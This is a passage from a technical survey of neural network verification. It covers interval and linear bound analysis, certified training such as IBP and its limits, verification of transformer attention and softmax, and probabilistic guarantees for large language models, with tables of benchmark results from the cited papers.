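Sometimes the backward pass only narrows the bounds. Suppose the constant in the output is 0.5 instead of 2. The real output is still positive, at least 0.5, but the forward analysis gives [−2.5, 4.5]. By the same reasoning, any violation must have h₂ at least 0.5 and h₁ at most 2.5, which limits x to [1.5, 2.5]. A second forward pass over this range gives h₁ in [1.5, 2.5], h₂ in [0.5, 1.5] and y in [0.5, 2.5]. None of these outputs is unsafe, so the property is proved. Splitting the input set in half would not have been enough, because the lower bound on [0, 2] is −0.5.

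Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) use this method on much deeper networks in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*. They study Decima, a neural network that decides which computing job a cluster should run next. Such a scheduler typically has more than 100 layers when written out as an ordinary layered network, whereas existing verifiers were designed for fewer than about 20. Forward analysis can lose precision at every layer, so tighter bounds in the early layers are especially valuable.

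In its general form, the backward pass solves two linear programs per neuron to find the neuron's smallest and largest values compatible with an unsafe output, using a linear approximation of the activation function. This takes much longer than a forward pass, but the analyser can process the neurons of a layer in parallel, and the number of linear programs grows only linearly with the number of neurons. Tighter bounds also help if the tool has to split into cases afterwards, by ruling out some of them.

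One of the properties was that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by giving false information about them. Wu and colleagues' tool, vegas, proved this for Decima in many, but not all, of the cases they tested. They report that vegas was significantly more precise and scalable than methods based on existing verifiers, and conclude that Decima's training may need adjusting.

### Making several splits at once

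Branch and bound normally runs the analysis again after every split. Ren, Zhang and colleagues try to skip some of these runs in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (July 2026). They observed that the lower bound on the margin nearly always rises as a tool adds sign conditions one after another. The bound never fell in 72% to 99% of the chains of splits, depending on the network.

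The tool BMiner uses this trend to predict when a case will be proved. For example, if the bound is −6 for the original problem and −4 after two splits, it has risen by 1 per split and should reach zero after six. BMiner therefore fixes six signs at once and analyses the result. If the bound is still negative, it makes a new estimate further on, and if it is positive, it checks whether fewer splits would have been enough. It then adds the opposite case of each split to the list. These cases cover all the remaining inputs, so a wrong prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

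Ren and colleagues tested BMiner on 500 problems with MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. They compared it with αβ-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound tool, and with Oliva, which concentrates on finding violations.

| Tool | Proved | Violations found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |
| αβ-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
| BMiner | 373 | 12 | 115 |

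BMiner's average time was 17% to 29% lower than αβ-CROWN's, depending on the network, although it was up to 17% slower on some problems. It settled only 14 more problems than αβ-CROWN. Oliva proved far fewer properties but found 44 violations, at least 32 of them in problems that BMiner left unsettled, so more than a quarter of BMiner's unsettled alarms are real. Running both BMiner and Oliva would settle at least 417 of the 500 problems, a larger gain than faster splitting gave.

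## Networks trained so that interval analysis succeeds

Whether boxes raise a false alarm depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes. For example, the first section's network has two identical hidden neurons. If their output weights are w and −w, the output is y = w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x) + 0.5, which equals 0.5 for every w and every x in [0, 1]. For positive w, interval arithmetic gives [0.5 − w, 0.5 + w]. If the safe set is y > 0, boxes prove the property when w is below 0.5 and raise a false alarm otherwise. Ordinary training does not favour a small w, because w never affects the output. Training that also rewards a high lower bound pushes w towards 0, which removes the false alarm once w falls below 0.5.

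Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, trained large networks through an abstract domain in this way. Their method, DiffAI, works because an abstract transformer is itself a calculation with the weights, so a computer can work out how a small change in each weight would move the final bounds, just as it does for the outputs in ordinary training. Singh and colleagues used DiffAI-trained networks for the large convolutional examples in their comparison of DeepZ and DeepPoly.

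Later in 2018, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that boxes, the least precise of the usual domains, are enough for this purpose. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses a different loss from DiffAI and increases the perturbation gradually during training.

### Training on the bound

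Gowal and colleagues describe the intervals entering an affine layer by their centres μ and their radii r, where a radius is half an interval's width. If the layer has the weight matrix W and the biases b, the new centres and radii are

μ_new = Wμ + b and r_new = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. These are the same intervals that the first section's rule gives, but a computer needs only two matrix multiplications for them instead of four. For a ReLU, the analyser goes back to the two ends, μ − r and μ + r, and applies the function to each.

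As an example, take an image of two pixels with the values 0.6 and 0.4, each of which may change by up to ε = 0.1. The hidden neurons before their ReLUs are

h₁′ = 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂′ = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.6.

Their centres are 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and −0.6 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 0. Their radii are 2·0.1 + 1·0.1 = 0.3 and 1·0.1 + 3·0.1 = 0.4. The intervals are therefore [0.5, 1.1] and [−0.4, 0.4]. The ReLUs leave the first unchanged and turn the second into [0, 0.4].

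Suppose the correct class has score z₁ = 2h₁ and the other class has score z₂ = h₁ + h₂. The worst-case margin is the smallest value of z₁ − z₂ that the box allows. Computing the difference as a single affine step, as in the first section, gives z₁ − z₂ = h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which proves that the class never changes. Gowal and colleagues found that training with this calculation works slightly but consistently better than bounding the scores separately.

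The training loss puts this margin into cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers. With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy is ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to zero for a large positive margin and grows as the margin falls. Because the box contains every output the network can produce, ℓ(m_worst) is at least as large as the loss on any image in the input set. The complete loss is

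L = κ·ℓ(m) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(m_worst),

where m is the margin on the unchanged image and κ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, m is 0.8 and m_worst is 0.1, so the terms are 0.37 and 0.64. With κ = ½, the loss is 0.51.

For small ε, the worst-case margin in this example is 0.8 − 7ε. At ε = 0, it equals the ordinary margin, and the loss is the ordinary loss. Gowal and colleagues start training with ε = 0 and κ = 1, then slowly raise ε to its target and lower κ to ½. In a deep network, every layer multiplies the radii by absolute weights, so the coefficient of ε can be very large before training, and the bounds at the target ε would be too wide to guide training. Experiments without the gradual increase of ε confirmed that it is necessary. Setting the target higher than the perturbation used in the final test often gives better results.

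The extra bounds take little time to compute. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with training on attacked images. A method by Eric Wong and colleagues, which trains on the same tighter bounds as DeepZ computes, took two minutes.

### The first results

Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with ordinary training and with training on attacked images. The attack was projected gradient descent with 200 steps and ten random starts. They then ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image to try to prove each image robust. "None" means the solver proved no images robust within its limits.

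| Images and ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 99.35% | 72.28% | none |
| | Attacked images | 99.41% | 98.66% | none |
| | IBP | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.35% | 0.37% | none |
| | Attacked images | 99.30% | 96.27% | none |
| | IBP | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 83.34% | 12.76% | none |
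| | Attacked images | 84.46% | 57.99% | none |
| | IBP | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 83.34% | 0% | none |
| | Attacked images | 79.67% | 24.05% | none |
| | IBP | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |

On the IBP networks, boxes alone proved nearly as many images as the exact solver. In the order of the table, they proved 97.08% and 91.79% of the MNIST images and 44.12% and 31.56% of the CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, boxes left 8.21% of the images unproved and the attack succeeded on 6.12%, so at most 2.09% of the images are false alarms. False alarms are more frequent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They make up at least 5.90% of the images there, because the solver proved that many that boxes could not, and at most 10.79%, based on the attack results.

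Boxes do far worse on ordinary networks, as they did in the AI2 experiments. The network trained on attacked images shows that resisting an attack doesn't ensure that robustness can be proved. At ε = 0.1, it resisted the attack on 98.66% of the MNIST images, but even the solver proved robustness for none of them.

Provability improved, but ordinary accuracy fell by about one percentage point on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and by 34 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies half of all unaltered photographs. It resisted the attack more often than the network trained on attacked images, but Gowal and colleagues point out that larger networks trained on attacked images had reached 47% accuracy under attack.

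They also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255. Using boxes, they proved robustness for 6.13% of the images. The IBP network classified 15.96% of the images correctly, compared with 51.16% for an ordinary network and 0.1% for random guessing.

### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

In practice, more precise domains usually train worse networks, even though one would expect them to force the network to give up less. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five analyses at ε = 0.3, then used each analysis to prove the robustness of the network it had trained. They measured the tightness of each analysis separately, on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of the share of images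 proved robust against ε.

| Analysis used in training | Tightness | Proved after training | Loss is continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | low |
| Symbolic expressions | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | low |
| Boxes, with DeepPoly for the final bound | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | high |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | high |

Boxes are by far the least precise analysis of the ordinary network but the best one to train with. The same held on most of the other datasets and networks. The exception was a fully connected network for pictures of clothing, where boxes with DeepPoly for the final bound proved 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for boxes alone.

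Tightness can't be harmful in itself. Symbolic expressions, for example, prove everything that boxes do on any given network. With the weights that let boxes prove the most images, the symbolic analysis therefore proves at least as many, so its best network is at least as good. The difficulty must lie in finding the weights. Training searches for them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the loss that can keep this search from finding good weights.

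The first is discontinuity. Consider the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1] and a single weight w between −1 and 1. Its smallest output is always 1, and boxes compute this exactly. DeepPoly uses the lower line 0 when w is 0 or less, which also gives the bound 1. When w is positive, it uses the lower line x + w, whose smallest value is w − 1, so the bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past 0. Just before the drop the bound is constant, so its gradient is zero and training can't use it to avoid the drop. Symbolic expressions also cause jumps, at the points where a ReLU changes from unstable to stable and the analyser starts to keep its expression.

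The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. With boxes, the final bound is piecewise linear in the weights of the first layer. DeepZ multiplies each unstable ReLU's input by u/(u − l), where l and u are bounds that also depend on the weights, and later layers combine these ratios into more complicated fractions. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the numerator and denominator can be polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. In one experiment, DeepZ gave a better bound than boxes at every point along the search path, but the search with DeepZ stopped early and ended at a worse value.

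Every tighter analysis in the table has at least one of the two defects. This fits the explanation but doesn't show how much each defect matters. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the defects by changing the ReLU approximations, but removing one defect often introduced another or loosened the bounds, and none of the variants beat boxes.

Smoothing the loss while leaving the analysis unchanged gives better evidence that the shape of the loss was the obstacle. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes training on the average loss over small random changes to the weights, which evens out jumps and narrow dips. Trained this way, networks using tight analyses gave better results than the leading methods in many settings on the same network architecture.

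### What boxes can and cannot prove in principle

Training can produce a network that interval analysis handles precisely only if such a network exists. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that one exists for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region. For any tolerance δ greater than zero, some ReLU network approximates f so that, for every box B in the region, interval arithmetic gives an output interval that extends at most δ beyond the true range of f on B.

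The construction divides the range of f into thin horizontal slices and builds one subnetwork for each. The subnetwork outputs 0 where f is below its slice and 1 where f is above it. The sum of these outputs, multiplied by the slice height, is a staircase approximation of f. Adding intervals usually loses precision, but here nearly all the terms reach their extremes at the same inputs. The subnetworks for slices between the minimum and maximum of f on B all output 0 where f is smallest and 1 where f is largest. Only the few slices at either end of that range contribute an error.

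Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the result to other activation functions that can imitate a step. They also showed why it doesn't provide a practical way to convert networks into equivalent ones that boxes analyse precisely. If any network could be converted quickly, running the box analysis on the converted network would quickly give the original's approximate output range, which is computationally hard to find.

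Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved limits on interval analysis in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their main example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output should be negative around the two outer points and positive around the middle one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the radius around each point must be less than 1. They proved that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size, lets interval analysis prove the correct sign for every radius below 1.

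The proof starts at −1 and 1, where the output has to change sign. A network that is right for every radius below 1 is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so its output at −1 is 0. Its output at 1 is 0 for the same reason. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the outputs that interval arithmetic computes for some interval strictly between them include that value. So the computed outputs for some interval [a, b] inside (−1, 1) include 0. Any larger interval around 0 that contains [a, b] and stays inside (−1, 1) also gives an alarm, which is false because the actual outputs there are positive.

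The two theorems are compatible because every radius below 1 has a suitable network, although no single network works for all of them. Let f(x) = 1 − |x|, which has the correct sign around all three points. Within a radius ρ of 0, its smallest value is 1 − ρ. By the approximation theorem, there is a network for which boxes give a lower bound of at least 1 − ρ − δ, which is positive if ρ is less than 1 − δ. The same calculation works at −2 and 2. A choice of δ = 0.005 is enough to prove a radius of 0.99, but a radius of 0.999 requires a smaller δ and therefore a different network.

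Another theorem limits what box analysis can prove about networks with one hidden layer, even at smaller radii. The points are again 2 apart, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. For any radius α up to 1, box analysis cannot prove such a network robust on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up, which is nine points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for a radius of 0.1. The limit is in the analysis, because robust networks with one hidden layer exist for any number of points. This theorem also doesn't contradict the approximation theorem, which allows more layers.

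Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between the best provable accuracy, about 60% in 2021, and the best ordinary accuracy, over 95%. The three-point theorem can't explain this gap alone, because benchmarks test one fixed radius, and the approximation theorem shows that a suitable network exists for any fixed radius small enough to keep the classes apart. But that network may be impractically large, and nothing guarantees that training would find it or that it would classify new images well.

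### Certified training in 2026

Most recent methods of certified training (training for provable robustness) combine the box bound with attacks. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted sum of the box loss and the loss on an attacked image. SABR propagates a smaller box around an attacked image instead of the whole input set. Unlike the box loss alone, neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the final proofs are still sound because a separate verifier produces them after training. The results below use αβ-CROWN, the branch-and-bound tool from the previous section, as the verifier.

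Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network already trained on attacked images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) instead trains it to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original, and adds the box loss. This second method, AD-CERT, proved more images robust than De Palma's on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), but had lower standard accuracy.

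Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, questioned how much of the reported progress is real. They used the same automatic search to find good training settings for older and newer methods, with 300 trials per method and benchmark, and plain IBP improved considerably. The table compares it with the mixed method that proved the most images, which is AD-CERT in the first three rows and the retuned MTL-IBP in the last. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then the share of images proved. The last column gives the standard accuracy of Melis and colleagues' teachers, which have the same architecture as AD-CERT.

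| Images and ε | Plain IBP, retuned | Best mixed method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52% / 94.00% | 98.85% / 93.98% | 99.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18% / 55.99% | 79.21% / 65.08% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% / 35.35% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 73.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12% / 21.60% | 39.75% / 30.67% | 46.78% |

The newer methods help a great deal at small perturbations but very little at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the proved share has risen by less than four percentage points since 2018, and plain IBP accounts for most of that increase. SortNet, a special architecture without ReLUs, does better at this perturbation size, with 40.39% proved and 54.84% standard accuracy.

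Training for provability still reduces standard accuracy by seven to twenty percentage points on the photographs. The teachers avoid this loss, but αβ-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, did not prove any of them robust on any of the first ten images. De Palma tested 500 images per benchmark and also found that the teachers' provable robustness was poor. The weight of the box loss controls the trade-off between accuracy and provability. When Melis and colleagues reduced this weight on Tiny ImageNet, standard accuracy rose steadily, while the share of images proved robust rose at first and then collapsed.

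Even these figures are probably too high. Researchers commonly choose their training settings by looking at results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to keep their numbers comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, nearly all the results were worse. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images, because the separate images were a fifth of the training set.

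## Transformers: attention, softmax and the size of the network

The networks in the previous sections mostly combine affine steps with activation functions of a single number. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to analyse because they also multiply values that the network has computed. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for verifying them. Its test case, which later work often uses too, is a small transformer that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

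### What attention computes

A transformer first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Each layer then applies self-attention, which passes information between words, followed by a small ReLU network like those in the earlier sections.

In self-attention, affine steps turn the numbers for word i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score sᵢⱼ, which determines how much word i draws on word j, is the sum of the products of the entries of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

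pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)),

which are positive and sum to 1. The output for word i is the weighted average pᵢ₁v₁ + … + pᵢₙvₙ.

Linear expressions represent affine steps exactly because the weights are fixed. But attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and all of these can vary with the input. Splitting on every ReLU turned the problem into a linear program in each case for the aircraft networks, but it doesn't for transformers because the products and exponentials remain.

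Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, studied transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise linear replacement for softmax that makes exact verification possible. They handled the remaining products with a solver that accepts quadratic constraints. In tests on lane departure warning, the transformers were not necessarily more robust than ordinary networks.

### Bounding a product

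Let x lie in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Neither x − lₓ nor y − l_y is ever negative, so (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives a linear lower bound:

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y.

Similarly, (x − lₓ)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound:

xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·u_y.

Shi and colleagues use these bounds. The graph of each bound is a plane, and an analyser can substitute the bounds into later expressions as it does with the lines for a ReLU.

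For example, let x = 2 + e and y = 2 − e, where e is an input between −1 and 1. Both x and y lie in [1, 3], and their product is 4 − e², which lies in [3, 4]. Interval arithmetic gives [1, 9]. The lower plane is x + y − 1, which equals 3 for every e and so matches the product's true minimum. The upper plane is 3x + y − 3 = 5 + 2e, which can be as large as 7. If the safe set requires the product to stay below 6, the analyser raises a false alarm.

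A second upper plane follows from (uₓ − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0. Here it is x + 3y − 3 = 5 − 2e, which can also reach 7. But the average of two sound upper bounds is also sound, and the average of these two planes is 5 for every e, which proves the property.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) built the verifier BuFFeT on such mixtures. The smaller of two upper planes U₁ and U₂ equals U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). Replacing this ReLU with a lower line of slope α, for any α from 0 to 1, gives the bound (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. The planes of Shi and colleagues correspond to α = 0. One version of BuFFeT uses DeepPoly's area rule to set α to either 0 or 1. The other adjusts the slopes step by step, in the direction that raises the final margin, until the margin is positive or time runs out. The tool αβ-CROWN tunes its bounds for ordinary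 networks in a similar way, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in their report on the verification competition, *VNN-COMP 2026*.

Zonotopes can give tighter bounds in the example. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) multiply out the two expressions, keep the linear terms and bound the rest with new noise terms. For (2 + e)(2 − e), the linear terms cancel, leaving 4 − e². Bounding −e² by [−1, 1] gives [3, 5] for the product, and using that a square is never negative gives the exact range, [3, 4].

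### Weights that sum to 1

Shi and colleagues bound softmax by bounding each exponential, then the sum of the exponentials, then the reciprocal of that sum, and finally the product of each exponential and the reciprocal. This gives sound bounds for each weight, but the bounds also allow weights that don't sum to 1.

Suppose a sentence has two words, whose values are 10 and 12 and whose scores each lie in [−1, 1]. Their softmax weights, p₁ and p₂, then each lie between 0.119 and 0.881. Bounding the weights separately gives the output 10p₁ + 12p₂ a range of about [2.6, 19.4]. The output can't be as low as 2.6, because that would require both weights to take their smallest value, and they would then sum to 0.238 instead of 1. Substituting p₁ = 1 − p₂ turns the output into 10 + 2p₂, which lies in [10.2, 11.8]. If the safe set requires an output above 9, this narrower range avoids the false alarm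 that the separate bounds would raise.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact range of a softmax-weighted average when the values are fixed and each score has its own interval. Raising a word's score increases the average if the word's value is above the average and decreases it if the value is below. At the maximum, therefore, the words with values above the average have their highest scores and the others have their lowest. Once the values are sorted, it only remains to find where to divide them into these two groups. For 32 words there are 33 possible divisions, compared with more than four billion combinations of highest and lowest scores.

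Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound from the score intervals alone, so any improvement has to use relations between the scores, or between scores and values. On image classifiers with attention, their method proved about as much as α-CROWN and branch and bound, or more, in much less time.

### Input sets for text

A small change to a word's embedding usually gives a list of numbers that belongs to no word, whereas a small change to every pixel of a photograph gives another photograph. Shi and colleagues nevertheless define X as a ball in embedding space, where the embeddings of one or two words may move by up to a distance ε and the rest of the sentence stays fixed. A proof covers every real word inside the ball, but as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the ball may contain few meaningful words.

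When only one word can change, testing every substitution is simpler and gives a complete answer. Shi and colleagues replaced the word with every other word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the class. No closer word in the vocabulary changes the class, and this distance is well beyond the one their analysis could prove safe. However, the number of combinations multiplies when several words can change.

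The other common input set contains every version of a sentence that can be made by replacing words with synonyms from a finite list. If each word in a 20-word sentence has three synonyms, there are 4²⁰ versions, more than a trillion. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021), Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues enclose all versions of a sentence in one shape. Their tool, DeepT, proved a large share of such properties on sentences where trying every version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

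A proof of this kind covers real sentences, but only those that the lists can produce. It doesn't cover a spelling mistake, an extra word or a paraphrase that changes the word order. If the lists contain synonyms that change the meaning, the property itself is wrong. As with the box around the rotated photographs, an alarm may come from a point in the shape that corresponds to no sentence.

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a method that allows more general sets of changes. It trains and verifies decoder-only transformers, the design that most text generators use.

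### How precision falls with depth

Shi and colleagues tested transformers with one to three layers, which used 256 numbers per word in the attention part and 512 in the ReLU part. They left out the usual division by the standard deviation of a word's numbers because removing it makes the bounds tighter, and accuracy stayed about the same.

The next table gives the average radius proved when one word's embedding may move, over ten correctly classified reviews of at most 32 words. The radius is a straight-line distance between embeddings. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and SST contains sentences from film reviews.

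| Data | Layers | Boxes | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With boxes, each added layer divides the radius by about 300 to 1,400. Linear bounds lose much less, but on Yelp the radius they give still falls from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the class. That distance hardly changes as layers are added, which suggests that most of the decline comes from the analysis rather than the networks. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an embedding that belongs to no word might change the class at a smaller distance.

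The radii do reflect how the networks work. In a one-layer network, the words with the smallest proved radius relative to the size of their embeddings included "terrible", "great" and "best". The largest relative radii belonged mostly to full stops and words such as "the".

Every output of an attention layer depends on every word, so back-substitution through attention has to keep coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues avoid this by expressing the attention outputs directly in terms of the words that may change. They use back-substitution only between attention layers. On smaller Yelp networks, full back-substitution proved an average radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the combined method proved 0.946 in 26 seconds. A purely forward pass took 12 seconds but proved only 0.599.

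DeepT represents the ball exactly instead of enclosing it in a box. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball of radius ε are 16ε from the centre. An ordinary zonotope starts from such a box because its noise terms vary independently. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes can also limit the combined size of a group of noise terms. For example, 3e₁ + 4e₂ can reach 7 if both terms range over [−1, 1], but only 5 if e₁² + e₂² is at most 1. Bonaert and colleagues report average radii 28 times as large as the previous best method could prove. Every alarm the older method raised at distances between the two radii was therefore false. Their full set of experiments requires a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

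Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on networks of up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of Google's text model BERT. They ran 140 tasks per network and let one word change in each task. The table gives the average time to find the largest provable radius on SST, using two graphics processors.

| Network | Planes of Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, area rule | BuFFeT, tuned slopes |
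|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 2 layers | 0.17 s | 0.26 s | 15 s |
| 3 layers | 1.1 s | 1.8 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11 s | 13 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

With one layer, all three methods proved similar radii. With six layers, the area rule proved up to 1.8 times the radius of the original planes, and tuned slopes up to 3.6 times. The area rule sometimes did worse than the original planes on the deeper networks, while the tuned slopes did worse in only one case. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also use adjustable bounds for products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, and they too found that the gain grows with depth.

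No exact solver provides the right answers for softmax transformers of this size, so these comparisons don't show how many false alarms remain. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs attention networks that are robust by design, so any alarm on them must be false. The construction keeps each word's highest-scoring partner the same over the whole input set and makes the classification margin larger than any change that attention can cause.

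### How large a transformer can be

In 2020, Shi and colleagues left out BERT and similar models because no method could bound them tightly. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition are still tiny, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters (weights and biases).

Research prototypes have gone much further. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a zonotope method that uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1. On one processor core, it takes 0.7 seconds per example on BERT-tiny. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, it takes about 18 seconds to bound the scores of all 50,257 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

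The usefulness of the bounds also depends on how many properties they prove. On BERT-tiny, the method proved 95% to 98% of the properties, while α-CROWN proved 80% to 90% in 11 seconds each. But the comparison is rough, because α-CROWN ran on a modified, less accurate copy of the network with only ten examples.

Winninger and colleagues are more cautious about language models. Their zonotopes can include linear equations, which could express the sum constraint, and noise terms that are either −1 or 1, which allow ReLUs to be represented exactly. Computing exact bounds for these shapes can take exponential time, so they use a faster approximation. They expect it to lose so much precision that the method needs further work before it is usable on large language models.

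Long texts are a separate obstacle. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured this on gated recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. For a token 64 positions back, the linear-bound method CROWN could prove only a tenth of the radius it proved for the adjacent token. The time per bound grew roughly with the square of the distance, and α-CROWN ran out of memory at a distance of 16. More hardware can help with time and memory, but it doesn't make the bounds from the same calculation tighter. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) verifies networks using two methods for dividing large models among several graphics processors.

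### Other guarantees for large language models

Randomized smoothing has produced guarantees for much larger models without propagating a set of inputs through the network. It runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem gives a distance within which the majority answer cannot change. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and in practice it has a small chance of being wrong because the majority is estimated from samples.

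*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that the usual theorem assumes Gaussian noise, which has no clear meaning for tokens. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its rules), alters the characters of a prompt instead. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens this to an assumption about the probability that the attack fails, so its guarantee is also probabilistic.

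*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) fixes the prompt to obtain strict bounds on the probability of an acceptable response, for language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every possible response. BEAVER explores the responses as a tree, always continuing with the most probable unfinished branch, and checks each complete response. If it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.6 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.1, the true probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

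These bounds are sound at every step and cover all possible responses, but X contains only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues cover many prompts by sampling them, which makes the result statistical again. In tests on privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts they sampled from were risky for every model.

### Writing a safe set for free text

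For a review classifier, the safe set is one inequality between two scores. For the next token of GPT-2, it can be a list of inequalities that keep one token's score above all the others. Neither form works for a property such as "the answer is harmless", because many sequences of tokens can express the same harmful content. Input specifications pose a similar difficulty. Singh and colleagues note that properties that go beyond the neighbourhood of a particular example are hard to write for language, because the individual numbers the network processes have no clear meaning.

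Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal definition. They require only a check that always gives the same verdict on the same response, such as a string search, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, or another neural network. The guarantee is relative to that check. If the check searches for a private telephone number written in digits, a response that spells the number out in words is counted as safe in the computed probability, however tight the bounds are.

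## How many problems a simple forward analysis settles

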